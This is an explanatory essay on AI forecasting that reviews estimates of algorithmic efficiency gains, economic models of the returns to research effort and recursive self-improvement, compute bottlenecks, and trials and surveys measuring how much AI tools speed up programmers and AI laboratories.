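That extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate for 2023 extends the line by about five orders of magnitude, and the first version of the paper extended it to about 10²³. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction moves the total from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860, even if the lines still match the experiments at 10¹⁶ operations. The two scale-dependent improvements remained the majority of the gain throughout that range, so the 88% share is more robust than the 3,360 total. But researchers have also spent years learning how to train large Transformers and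 hardly any time on large LSTMs, which might do better with the same effort.

Mixture-of-experts may be a third idea whose advantage grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues gave it a constant factor of two, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies in which the advantage does grow, reaching 7-fold at 10²² operations in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other.

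### The reach of a few ideas

If most of the gain came from two inventions and growing compute, measured algorithmic progress can continue after invention stops. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which developers keep training the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer with ever more compute. The measured rate of progress then depends entirely on which older method is used for comparison. Efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but the rate is zero compared with ordinary Transformers, because the model is always twice as efficient as they are (if one accepts the constant factor of two).

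This means that someone forecasting in 2015, before the Transformer existed, would have underestimated the reach of one idea rather than a steady flow of many. By 2020, when Cotra wrote Bio Anchors, large language models were already Transformers, so she did not have to predict their growing advantage over LSTMs separately. In the figures above, all the gains after the Transformer multiply to only 9.6-fold (3.7 × 2.6) by 2023. Over six years that is about 1.46 times a year, much closer to Cotra's 1.3 than to three.

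In the substitution test with Alexander's figures, this rate gives about 20 years, compared with 22 at Cotra's rate and 13 at the threefold rate. On this reading, Cotra was nearly right about algorithmic progress, and most of the error must have come from something else.

Scale dependence also gives some support to Hanson's suggestion that ideas follow hardware. Forethought argues that more compute makes ideas that work better at scale easier to notice, since even a crude Transformer would beat a carefully tuned LSTM at today's scale. Using figures from the paper's first version, it estimates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months with compute growing as it did, but would have doubled about every 13 months for models held at 10¹⁸ operations. Whether progress could keep accelerating without more chips also depends partly on this scale dependence. But someone still had to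 invent the Transformer, and the experiments don't show how long that would have taken with different people or budgets.

These measurements also test only how well a model predicts text from one dataset. Such a test shows little of the gain from better training data or from anything developers do after the main stage of training. Much of the recent work at AI companies has been in these two areas.

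### Human work on data

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, notes that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design and training setup as Meta's much older Llama 2 but is far better. Millidge thinks the main difference is their training data. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 learned from large amounts of synthetic text (written by other models) focused on mathematics, programming and exam questions. Companies also pay doctors and scientists to write questions with worked answers, and build copies of popular websites where AI agents can practise. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, each had revenue of about $1 billion.

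Millidge argued from experience, without detailed measurements, and suggested testing the claim by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran roughly this test. They took a published model recipe and a public dataset for each of several years from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. On a log scale, data accounted for about two thirds of the gain.

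Multiplied together, the two gains would come to 44-fold, but they overlap, so moving from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 gave only about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. That is well below the threefold annual rate. Patel and Han say their estimate may be too low because their models were tiny, some innovations help only at scale or with long texts, and they tested neither synthetic data nor data from paid experts.

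Tests on small models may also lead researchers to overestimate the value of careful filtering. A large model can learn from mediocre text, and a developer who discards most of the text has to repeat the rest many times. Forethought mentions a study in which filtering helped at low compute but did harm once compute was high enough. Patel and Han add that design improvements are worth more than their efficiency gains alone, because many stop very large training runs from failing.

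Nanochat, a small project that matches GPT-2's performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, provides a rough check. Training it costs about $73, whereas OpenAI paid about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* divides this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for tuning the software to the chips and 8 for better data. The split is largely guesswork by someone who admits having no experience training language models. But excluding hardware, the saving is 100-fold over seven years, or 1.9-fold a year, however the rest is divided.

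Distillation can make efficiency gains look much larger. According to Epoch AI, the early distilled model DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's ability with only 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the original, which DistilBERT depends on. Some estimates of algorithmic progress try to exclude distilled models and still find very fast progress, so distillation can't be the whole explanation.

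If Millidge is right, much of what forecasters missed was research effort rather than ingenuity, although filtering methods and synthetic data involve new ideas. Millidge moved towards later timelines because of this, reasoning that a system that needs so much hand-made material still lacks something essential to general intelligence. Unlike scale dependence, data explains why, as Epoch AI notes, models improved a good deal in the year before Ho wrote even though training compute hardly grew.

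### Company secrets

If the best methods were secret, outsiders would have had trouble forecasting them. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) looked for such methods in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exams, to its training compute, release period and developer. The part of the score that these three factors don't explain is specific to the model.

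A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which lets us convert any other effect into compute:

equivalent factor of compute = 10^(effect / 0.79).

For the same compute and developer, models from the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, had log-odds 0.69 higher than models from the first. This amounts to a 7.5-fold efficiency gain from methods that the whole field shared. The two periods are typically about 20 months apart, so efficiency grew by a factor of roughly 3.5 per year, close to the estimate of Ho and colleagues. But this annual rate is not very reliable, because models from the middle period already had log-odds 0.70 higher than those from the first. Taken literally, these results mean that all the shared progress came in one jump and then stopped.

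Differences between developers were much larger. Microsoft used compute about 61 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. Microsoft is known for its small Phi models, which it trained largely on synthetic data, so its advantage probably comes largely from data that resembles exam questions. Efficiency also varied a lot among models from the same company. After adjusting for compute and date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

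These advantages mattered much less at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models to compute. They compare Llama 2 with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used 5,000 times as much training compute. This exaggerates the growth of compute at the frontier, because GPT-4 came out before Llama 2 and had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Starting from GPT-4 would make the increase about 200-fold. By their formula, that would still add 1.8 in log-odds, compared with 0.7 for shared progress. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outsider's estimate, but compute remained the main factor when they left such estimates out.

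Efficiency made far more difference to small models. The compute needed to reach a low fixed score fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. This helps to explain how the MIRI post could report efficiency gains of 60-fold a year while compute explained most of the progress in the most capable models. The two findings measured different things, and an AGI timeline depends mainly on progress in the most capable models.

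### Falling prices

The price of using AI has fallen faster than most estimates of training efficiency would suggest. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run models on several benchmarks between April 2024 and late 2025. For a given score, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Some of that came from cheaper chips and some from companies cutting their margins. To remove the effect of margins, they looked only at open models, which any company can offer, so competition should keep margins thin. After also allowing for cheaper chips, they estimated algorithmic progress at about threefold a year.

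This fall is in the cost of running a model, not of training one, so it supports Ho and colleagues less strongly than it appears to. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* attributes most of the fall to distillation, since small models improve whenever developers have a better large model to copy. The rate also depended heavily on the level of ability. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

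Roodman (2026) found a faster average in *The plunging price of thought*, a September report for Epoch AI. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, the price of a given score had fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08). In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) give the example of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, which cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. That fall, around 80-fold a year, is an extreme case.

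The 13-fold figure partly reflects cheaper hardware and narrower profit margins, so it can't replace the threefold rate in a model like Cotra's. Although answers became cheaper, *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running a whole benchmark on the best models stayed flat or rose, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. A forecaster who ignored falling prices would have predicted far too late a date for when most people could afford a given ability, but not necessarily for when AI would first have it.

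### Reasoning training

The best recent example of a new idea is probably reasoning training, in which developers reward a model for reaching correct answers after writing out its thoughts. Gundlach and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that this improves a model about as much as using ten times more training compute, though the resulting models cost more to run. None of the training-efficiency studies above fully captures this gain, and the Mertens study deliberately excluded reasoning models.

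Even this idea depended on scale. A model learns nothing from rewards until it sometimes succeeds, and Millidge argues that the method began to work once ordinary training had made models good enough to succeed occasionally. Forethought thinks the gains probably grow with compute, but nobody has measured this cleanly.

Multiplying Patel and Han's 15-fold gain from data and recipes by 10 for reasoning training gives a very rough total of 150-fold over six years, or 2.3 times a year. In the substitution test, this rate shortens Cotra's 22 years to about 15, compared with 13 at the threefold rate. So Cotra underestimated progress in methods and data, though perhaps by less than the usual figure implies. If data supplied two thirds of the 15-fold gain, reasoning training accounts for 46% of the total on a log scale, data for about 35%, and all other improvements to model recipes for less than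 20%.

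## Economic estimates of the returns to research effort

Economists estimate the returns to research effort by comparing growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in the research behind it, because the rate of progress alone doesn't show how much work it took. These estimates matter most for predicting what happens once AI does the research.

Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than people, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow (quoted in Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). "Unquestionably" is too strong, because Good didn't consider how much harder each improvement might be than the last. If a machine is twice as good at research but its next problem is three times as hard, progress slows.

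In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research problems get harder over time. As summarized in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research. An intelligence explosion is still possible, since a growing AI workforce might supply the extra research. That depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the problems.

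### The growth model

Most estimates use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

rate of improvement = θ × A^(1−β) × L^λ.

A is efficiency, L is research labour, and θ is a constant for researchers' productivity. The exponent λ describes how well people can work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is lower, progress speeds up by less because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed group of researchers raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is positive, as Bloom and colleagues found, that percentage falls as efficiency rises.

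Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, θ × L^λ / A^β. This stays constant only if L^λ grows as fast as A^β, which means that

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of L.

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. If r is 2, each doubling of research effort brings two doublings of efficiency. (Strictly, r concerns the cumulative total of research, but with steady growth the total and the yearly amount grow at the same rate.)

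A steady trend in efficiency therefore already depends on growing research effort. Suppose λ and β are both 1, and research labour and efficiency both triple every year. After five years, efficiency is 243 times its starting level. If research labour had stayed constant, efficiency would be only about 6.5 times its starting level.

So a forecaster who extends the trend in algorithmic progress has already allowed for more researchers, perhaps without realising it, and adding an allowance for hiring would count them twice. This weakens the claim that forecasters overlook the growth of research effort, at least for people who extrapolated algorithmic progress at its measured rate. These forecasters could even overestimate future research effort, because companies can't keep hiring at the current rate. OpenAI's staff has recently grown about 2.3-fold a year. A company of 5,000 people that kept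 this up for a decade would employ more than 20 million. Hiring would have to slow well before then, and AI would have to supply the missing growth in labour just to keep efficiency on its trend.

### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI can do all the research and the number of chips is fixed. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to

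A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β).

If λ is greater than β, r is above 1 and each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If r is 1, growth continues at a constant rate, and if r is below 1, it gradually slows.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. They start with a single AI researcher and assume that it takes two papers to double efficiency. After two months, there are two AI researchers on the same chips. What happens next depends on how many papers the later doublings need:

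| | Papers for each doubling | Months for each doubling | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.6 |
| Progress speeds up | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 |

Ideas get harder to find in both rows. In the second row, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and the equation gives infinitely many doublings within eight months. Real progress would reach physical limits first, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

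Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which efficiency doubles in the first month after full automation and r is 0.7. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but efficiency rises about 30-fold in a bit under a year.

### What the data give for r

With steady growth, the calculation is a simple division:

r = log(yearly growth factor of efficiency) / log(yearly growth factor of research input).

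For example, suppose research input grows 2.5-fold a year. The value of r then depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress one accepts:

| Efficiency gain per year | r |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| 3-fold | 1.2 |
| 10-fold | 2.5 |

All three rates have some support. Cunningham and colleagues take the lowest from Gundlach and colleagues' work on small models, and the other two are the usual estimate and Ho's best guess for Epoch AI. So whether AI research would speed itself up or slow down depends on which rate of algorithmic progress is right.

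The research input is just as hard to measure. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) explain in *Estimating Idea Production* that one could measure the input to chess programs by counting either the people who work on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. The narrow count usually grows faster in a young field because it starts from almost nothing. If efficiency triples each year, a narrow count that grows 2.5-fold a year gives an r of 1.2, while a broad count that grows 1.3-fold gives 4.2. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light in their study but left it out because they couldn't construct a series covering research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

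Erdil and colleagues also found that the data often can't show that research effort matters at all. In many cases, no measure of input fits the history of a technology significantly better than assuming that λ is zero, meaning that progress doesn't depend on how many people work on it. This is implausible, but it shows that these records provide little information about the size of the effect.

Eth and Davidson list Epoch AI's central estimates of r for several kinds of software:

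| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning games from limited data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |

The 90% range for image recognition alone is 0.8 to 2.4. For computer chips, Davidson had earlier estimated an r of about 7, or 5 for recent AI chips, though he may have overestimated both. Chips are a well-known case of ideas getting harder to find, so ideas can get harder to find even when r is far above 1.

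Eth and Davidson then adjusted the software figures by judgment. They thought that including improvements made after the main stage of training might double r, and that including new abilities, not just more efficient versions of old ones, might double it again. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4. They cut the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed number of chips, because the historical gains came while companies were adding chips. These adjustments are larger than the distance between most of the estimates and 1, so whether r exceeds 1 depends more on judgment than on the data.

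Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the number of published papers as the input for language models, image recognition and reinforcement learning. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models was the highest, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both included values below 1.

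Counting papers misses borrowed ideas. Transformers, for instance, use a technique inspired by work on image recognition. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's compute and staff since late 2022. In continuous growth rates (the natural logarithm of the yearly factor), research compute grew by about 1.3, staff by 0.85 and efficiency by 1.1. Giving compute two thirds of the weight, because it takes roughly that share of research spending,

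r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

This is half the estimate from papers, for the same kind of AI. It leaves out the academic research that OpenAI draws on, which has probably grown more slowly, so the true figure may be higher.

### How fast would the acceleration be?

Chan and colleagues calculated what the estimates from papers would mean after full automation. Averaged across the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes the growth rate proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of efficiency would therefore take about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as they assume, progress would be ten times as fast as today after 8.5 doublings, or about a year and a half.

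This timing is less robust than the estimates of r because it depends on the difference between λ and β, whereas r depends on their ratio. If both were half as large, r would be the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take 32 months instead of 17. A λ of 1.40 is also hard to believe, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio is more reliable than the exponents.

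Chan and colleagues, by contrast, start from roughly today's rate of progress, which could jump immediately with full automation. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of human research. That is equivalent to 20 million AI researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people at the leading companies. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

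Some of the acceleration could come from outside software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, working paper, April 2026) models a network in which progress in one field helps research in others and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive in the model if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns, so r for software alone could be below 1. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of work in other sectors produced a singularity, where the equations go to infinity, within six years.

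### The 15% threshold

These calculations assume that AI can already do all the research. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI was already helping enough for self-sustaining acceleration, which means that progress would keep speeding up without any growth in human labour or compute. Their condition multiplies the links in the research feedback loop:

returns to research effort × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1.

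They set the returns to research effort at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both grown about threefold a year. For the last link, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of 2.72. The middle link therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, which means each extra point has to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

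One more point on the index takes roughly 15% more effective compute. If r is 1, research effort must also grow by 15% for the next point to arrive as quickly as the last. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to keep up that pace it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

The best available figure is lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which appeared in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is

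log(4) / 16 ≈ 9% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain would give only 4%. To reach the threshold over the whole period, AI would have had to make research almost 12 times as productive.

But 9% is an average, and they expect the current figure to be higher. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would have added 17%, which is above the threshold.

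The threshold is only as reliable as the estimate of r behind it. With an r of 1.9, as in the study of language-model papers, it falls to 8%. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while inputs grow threefold, it falls to 7%. In both cases, the 9% would meet the threshold. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running AI coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If research input is now growing much faster than threefold a year without a matching rise in progress, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

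Two of the researchers behind the calibration called it "very loose" in a note for METR and said they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A figure for one company might also understate the feedback. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* presents a model in which improvements shared between organisations can make the whole field's progress self-amplifying, even if no single organisation's progress is.

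 In the same model, as *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds, rising research difficulty can later bring the amplification to an end.

### Do researchers need more chips?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. If progress needs labour and experiments in fairly fixed proportions, a million extra AI researchers will mostly wait for chips.

The size of this problem depends on how easily labour can replace compute. In a standard middle case, each input's influence equals its share of spending. If compute takes two thirds of spending, 1% more labour adds only a third of a percent to total research input. Ho and Whitfill note that this cuts the relevant value of r to a third. Their estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6, and acceleration on a fixed number of chips would need an unadjusted r above 3.

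Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how readily labour can replace compute. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, so they looked at how far the companies had shifted from people to chips. They measured replaceability by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, labour can readily replace compute, and if it is near 0, the two are needed in fixed proportions.

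Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of the model. When they counted raw compute, σ was 2.58, and plentiful AI labour could make up for a shortage of chips. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model, σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0. Raw compute had become cheaper, but models had grown so much that a full-size experiment had become more expensive. In this second version, acceleration with a fixed supply of chips is possible only if ideas get easier to find over time, which they consider fairly implausible.

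The data are not good enough to determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company. This implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the assumption could badly distort the second result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

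Even if labour and compute are hard to substitute, there may be room for a large speed-up before compute stops it. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a σ of about 0.83. Unlimited AI labour would then make software progress about 30 times as fast. This figure matches a formula with equal weights on labour and compute:

maximum speed-up = (1/2)^(−5) = 32.

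If compute had a weight of two thirds, the maximum speed-up would be (2/3)^(−5), or about 8. With a σ of 0.5 and equal weights, it would be only 2. These are all temporary accelerations rather than explosions, but an eightfold speed-up would still make most forecasts badly wrong.

Eth and Davidson give several reasons to think that AI could make do with fewer chips. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more of them. Whitfill and Wu's second version allows for this but assumes that companies use the same gains to train better models, so a full-size experiment takes as many chips as before. But researchers may not need full-size experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could also check experiments for bugs before running them and stop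 unpromising ones early.

Scale-dependent improvements raise a different problem. If new methods help mainly because companies keep training larger models, historical estimates of r include gains that wouldn't appear on a fixed number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they need more compute than is available. In that case, automated research could produce better algorithms that nobody has enough chips to use.

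They reply that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because growing compute made such methods worth finding. If the number of chips were fixed, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as some university laboratories already do. This is plausible, but r would then depend on a kind of research for which there is little historical data.

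### More researchers, better researchers and waiting

The standard model treats research labour as a quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models. If that implication is wrong, r leaves out much of what people mean by human ingenuity. Progress would then depend on making each copy of an AI system better, not just on running more copies.

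This could raise or lower the estimates. Ho and Whitfill point out that the returns to greater intelligence may be very high, which would raise r. But if the aim is to produce intelligence and not just efficiency, progress may have been much slower than the growth of effective compute, which would lower r.

Some evidence suggests that adding AI labour currently reaches diminishing returns sooner than adding human labour. METR paid for AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which people had already competed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. For people, each 1% gain cost about $2,500 of labour. This is only one task, and the figures for the agents come from a single run, but it suggests that adding copies of today's AI is a poor substitute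 for adding researchers.

Research also takes time, no matter how many researchers there are. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can last three months or more. Eth and Davidson answer that companies could use efficiency gains partly to shorten training. For instance, a 30-fold gain could cut each run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for building a better model.

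Ord shows that if each generation of AI takes a fixed time to build the next, progress can still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite by any particular date, no matter how large each improvement is. Becoming infinite by a particular date would require the time per generation to shrink rapidly towards zero, which Ord considers highly unlikely. The eight-month limit in Eth and Davidson's example therefore comes partly from treating improvement as continuous rather than as a series of generations. This distinction matters less for forecasting AGI, because AI only has to reach a certain level, and a few very large steps could be enough.

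### Fast progress without an explosion

AI labour could make a forecast far too late even if r is below 1. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make an argument of this kind in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The cognitive labour that AI can supply grows many times faster than the human research workforce, because companies keep adding chips and making models more efficient. Once AI can do the work of human researchers, total research effort should start to grow almost as fast as AI labour.

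We can add this to the growth model by letting the number of chips grow. The AI workforce then grows at the combined rate of chips and efficiency, and for r below 1 progress settles at

growth of A = r / (1 − r) × growth of chips.

The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The comparison below assumes that research gets a constant share of those chips, and that the human workforce would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year:

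| r | Yearly efficiency gain with human researchers | With AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 0.7 | 1.9-fold | 16-fold |

Neither case is an intelligence explosion, and progress in both would slow if the chip supply stopped growing. But a forecaster who extended the earlier trend would greatly underestimate progress in the second case. A shortage of compute for experiments would reduce the gain but might not eliminate it. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, with two thirds of the weight on compute, imply that efficiency would grow about sixfold a year instead of threefold.

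The weak point in MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument is the inference from the quantity of AI labour to the amount of useful research. If people still have to choose research directions or check results, their work will limit progress however many AI systems are available. We can use the growth of AI labour to estimate what would follow if AI could replace researchers, but not to predict when it will be able to.

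## How much AI assistance has sped up AI research so far

AI can speed up research long before it can replace researchers. The usual measure is uplift, the factor by which AI tools speed up the work of a person or laboratory. Someone with an uplift of 2 does in one day what would otherwise take two. Controlled trials have found much lower uplift than users report.

### Trials with programmers

Early experiments found that AI sped up programming a lot, but they used artificial tasks. In one, AI made programmers 56% faster at writing a basic web server, a task that probably resembles a lot of AI training data. Studies of real workplaces found 14 to 51% more output, but they counted things like lines of code, which AI can increase by writing longer programs.

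In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid both problems in a randomized trial for METR. They asked 16 developers to list real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers predicted how long each of the 246 tasks would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

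AI increased the developers' working time by 19%. They had expected a 24% reduction, and afterwards believed AI had reduced their time by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning experts 38%.

This slowdown may not have applied to programmers in general in early 2025, because the developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. The developers thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but they worked at 0.84 times their normal speed, so they overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5. That error is more worrying than the slowdown, because most evidence about uplift inside AI companies comes from staff estimates.

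METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones:

| Group | Change in time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, ten of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than these figures. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept the restriction.

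*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a 2026 reanalysis, tried to estimate how much difference the missing jobs and developers could make. The speed-up across the whole experiment was about 6%, or 20% under assumptions that deliberately favoured AI. Even 20% is far from a doubling, but nobody has measured the developers who stayed away, and they may have gained much more.

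Both trials tested AI from 2025, and METR believes AI was helping developers more by early 2026. METR is redesigning the study because it is harder to find people who will work without AI as it becomes more useful.

### What people report

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders, between February and April 2026. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question about value was worded.

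These answers can all be right if people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher uses AI to finish a normal 40-hour workload in 30 hours, then spends the other ten building charts that would have taken 90 hours by hand. The researcher has done 130 hours of work in 40 hours, a speed-up of 3.25 times. But value is the better measure for forecasting AI progress, and if the charts are worth only as much as ten hours of normal work, the week's output is just 1.25 times as valuable as a normal week's.

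Even the estimates of value may be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR was able to check public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

The trend in the answers may be more reliable than their level. Respondents put their uplift at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. If people exaggerate by the same factor every year, the exaggeration cancels out when we compare years, and uplift rose by about half from March 2025 to March 2026. However, the 2025 figure relies on memory, and the trial measured a slowdown at about that time, though among different people.

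### Reports from the laboratories

In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Fortune (2026) reports the remark, along with a similar claim by a pseudonymous OpenAI engineer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. This lower figure excludes throwaway scripts and experimental code, where AI probably writes a larger share.

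By the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work like the extra charts in the example above. Anthropic still expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. If its staff overestimated by the same factor of 1.5 as the developers in the first trial, the true figure would be about 2.7, but there is no particular reason to think the factor is the same.

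Epoch AI analysed 7,524 changes made to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from April 2025 to June 2026. It asked three AI models to estimate how long each change would take an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of days. Nobody could do that unaided, so AI must have had a large effect on those days. But the estimates come from AI models, and they measure how long a change would take to reproduce, not whether it was worth making.

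The hundredfold increase mentioned earlier in the share of OpenAI's research compute used by coding agents measures an input to research rather than a result. But it suggests that the company values the agents highly, since it could have used that compute for experiments.

In October 2026, when Google DeepMind released a new model and its safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Argon scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

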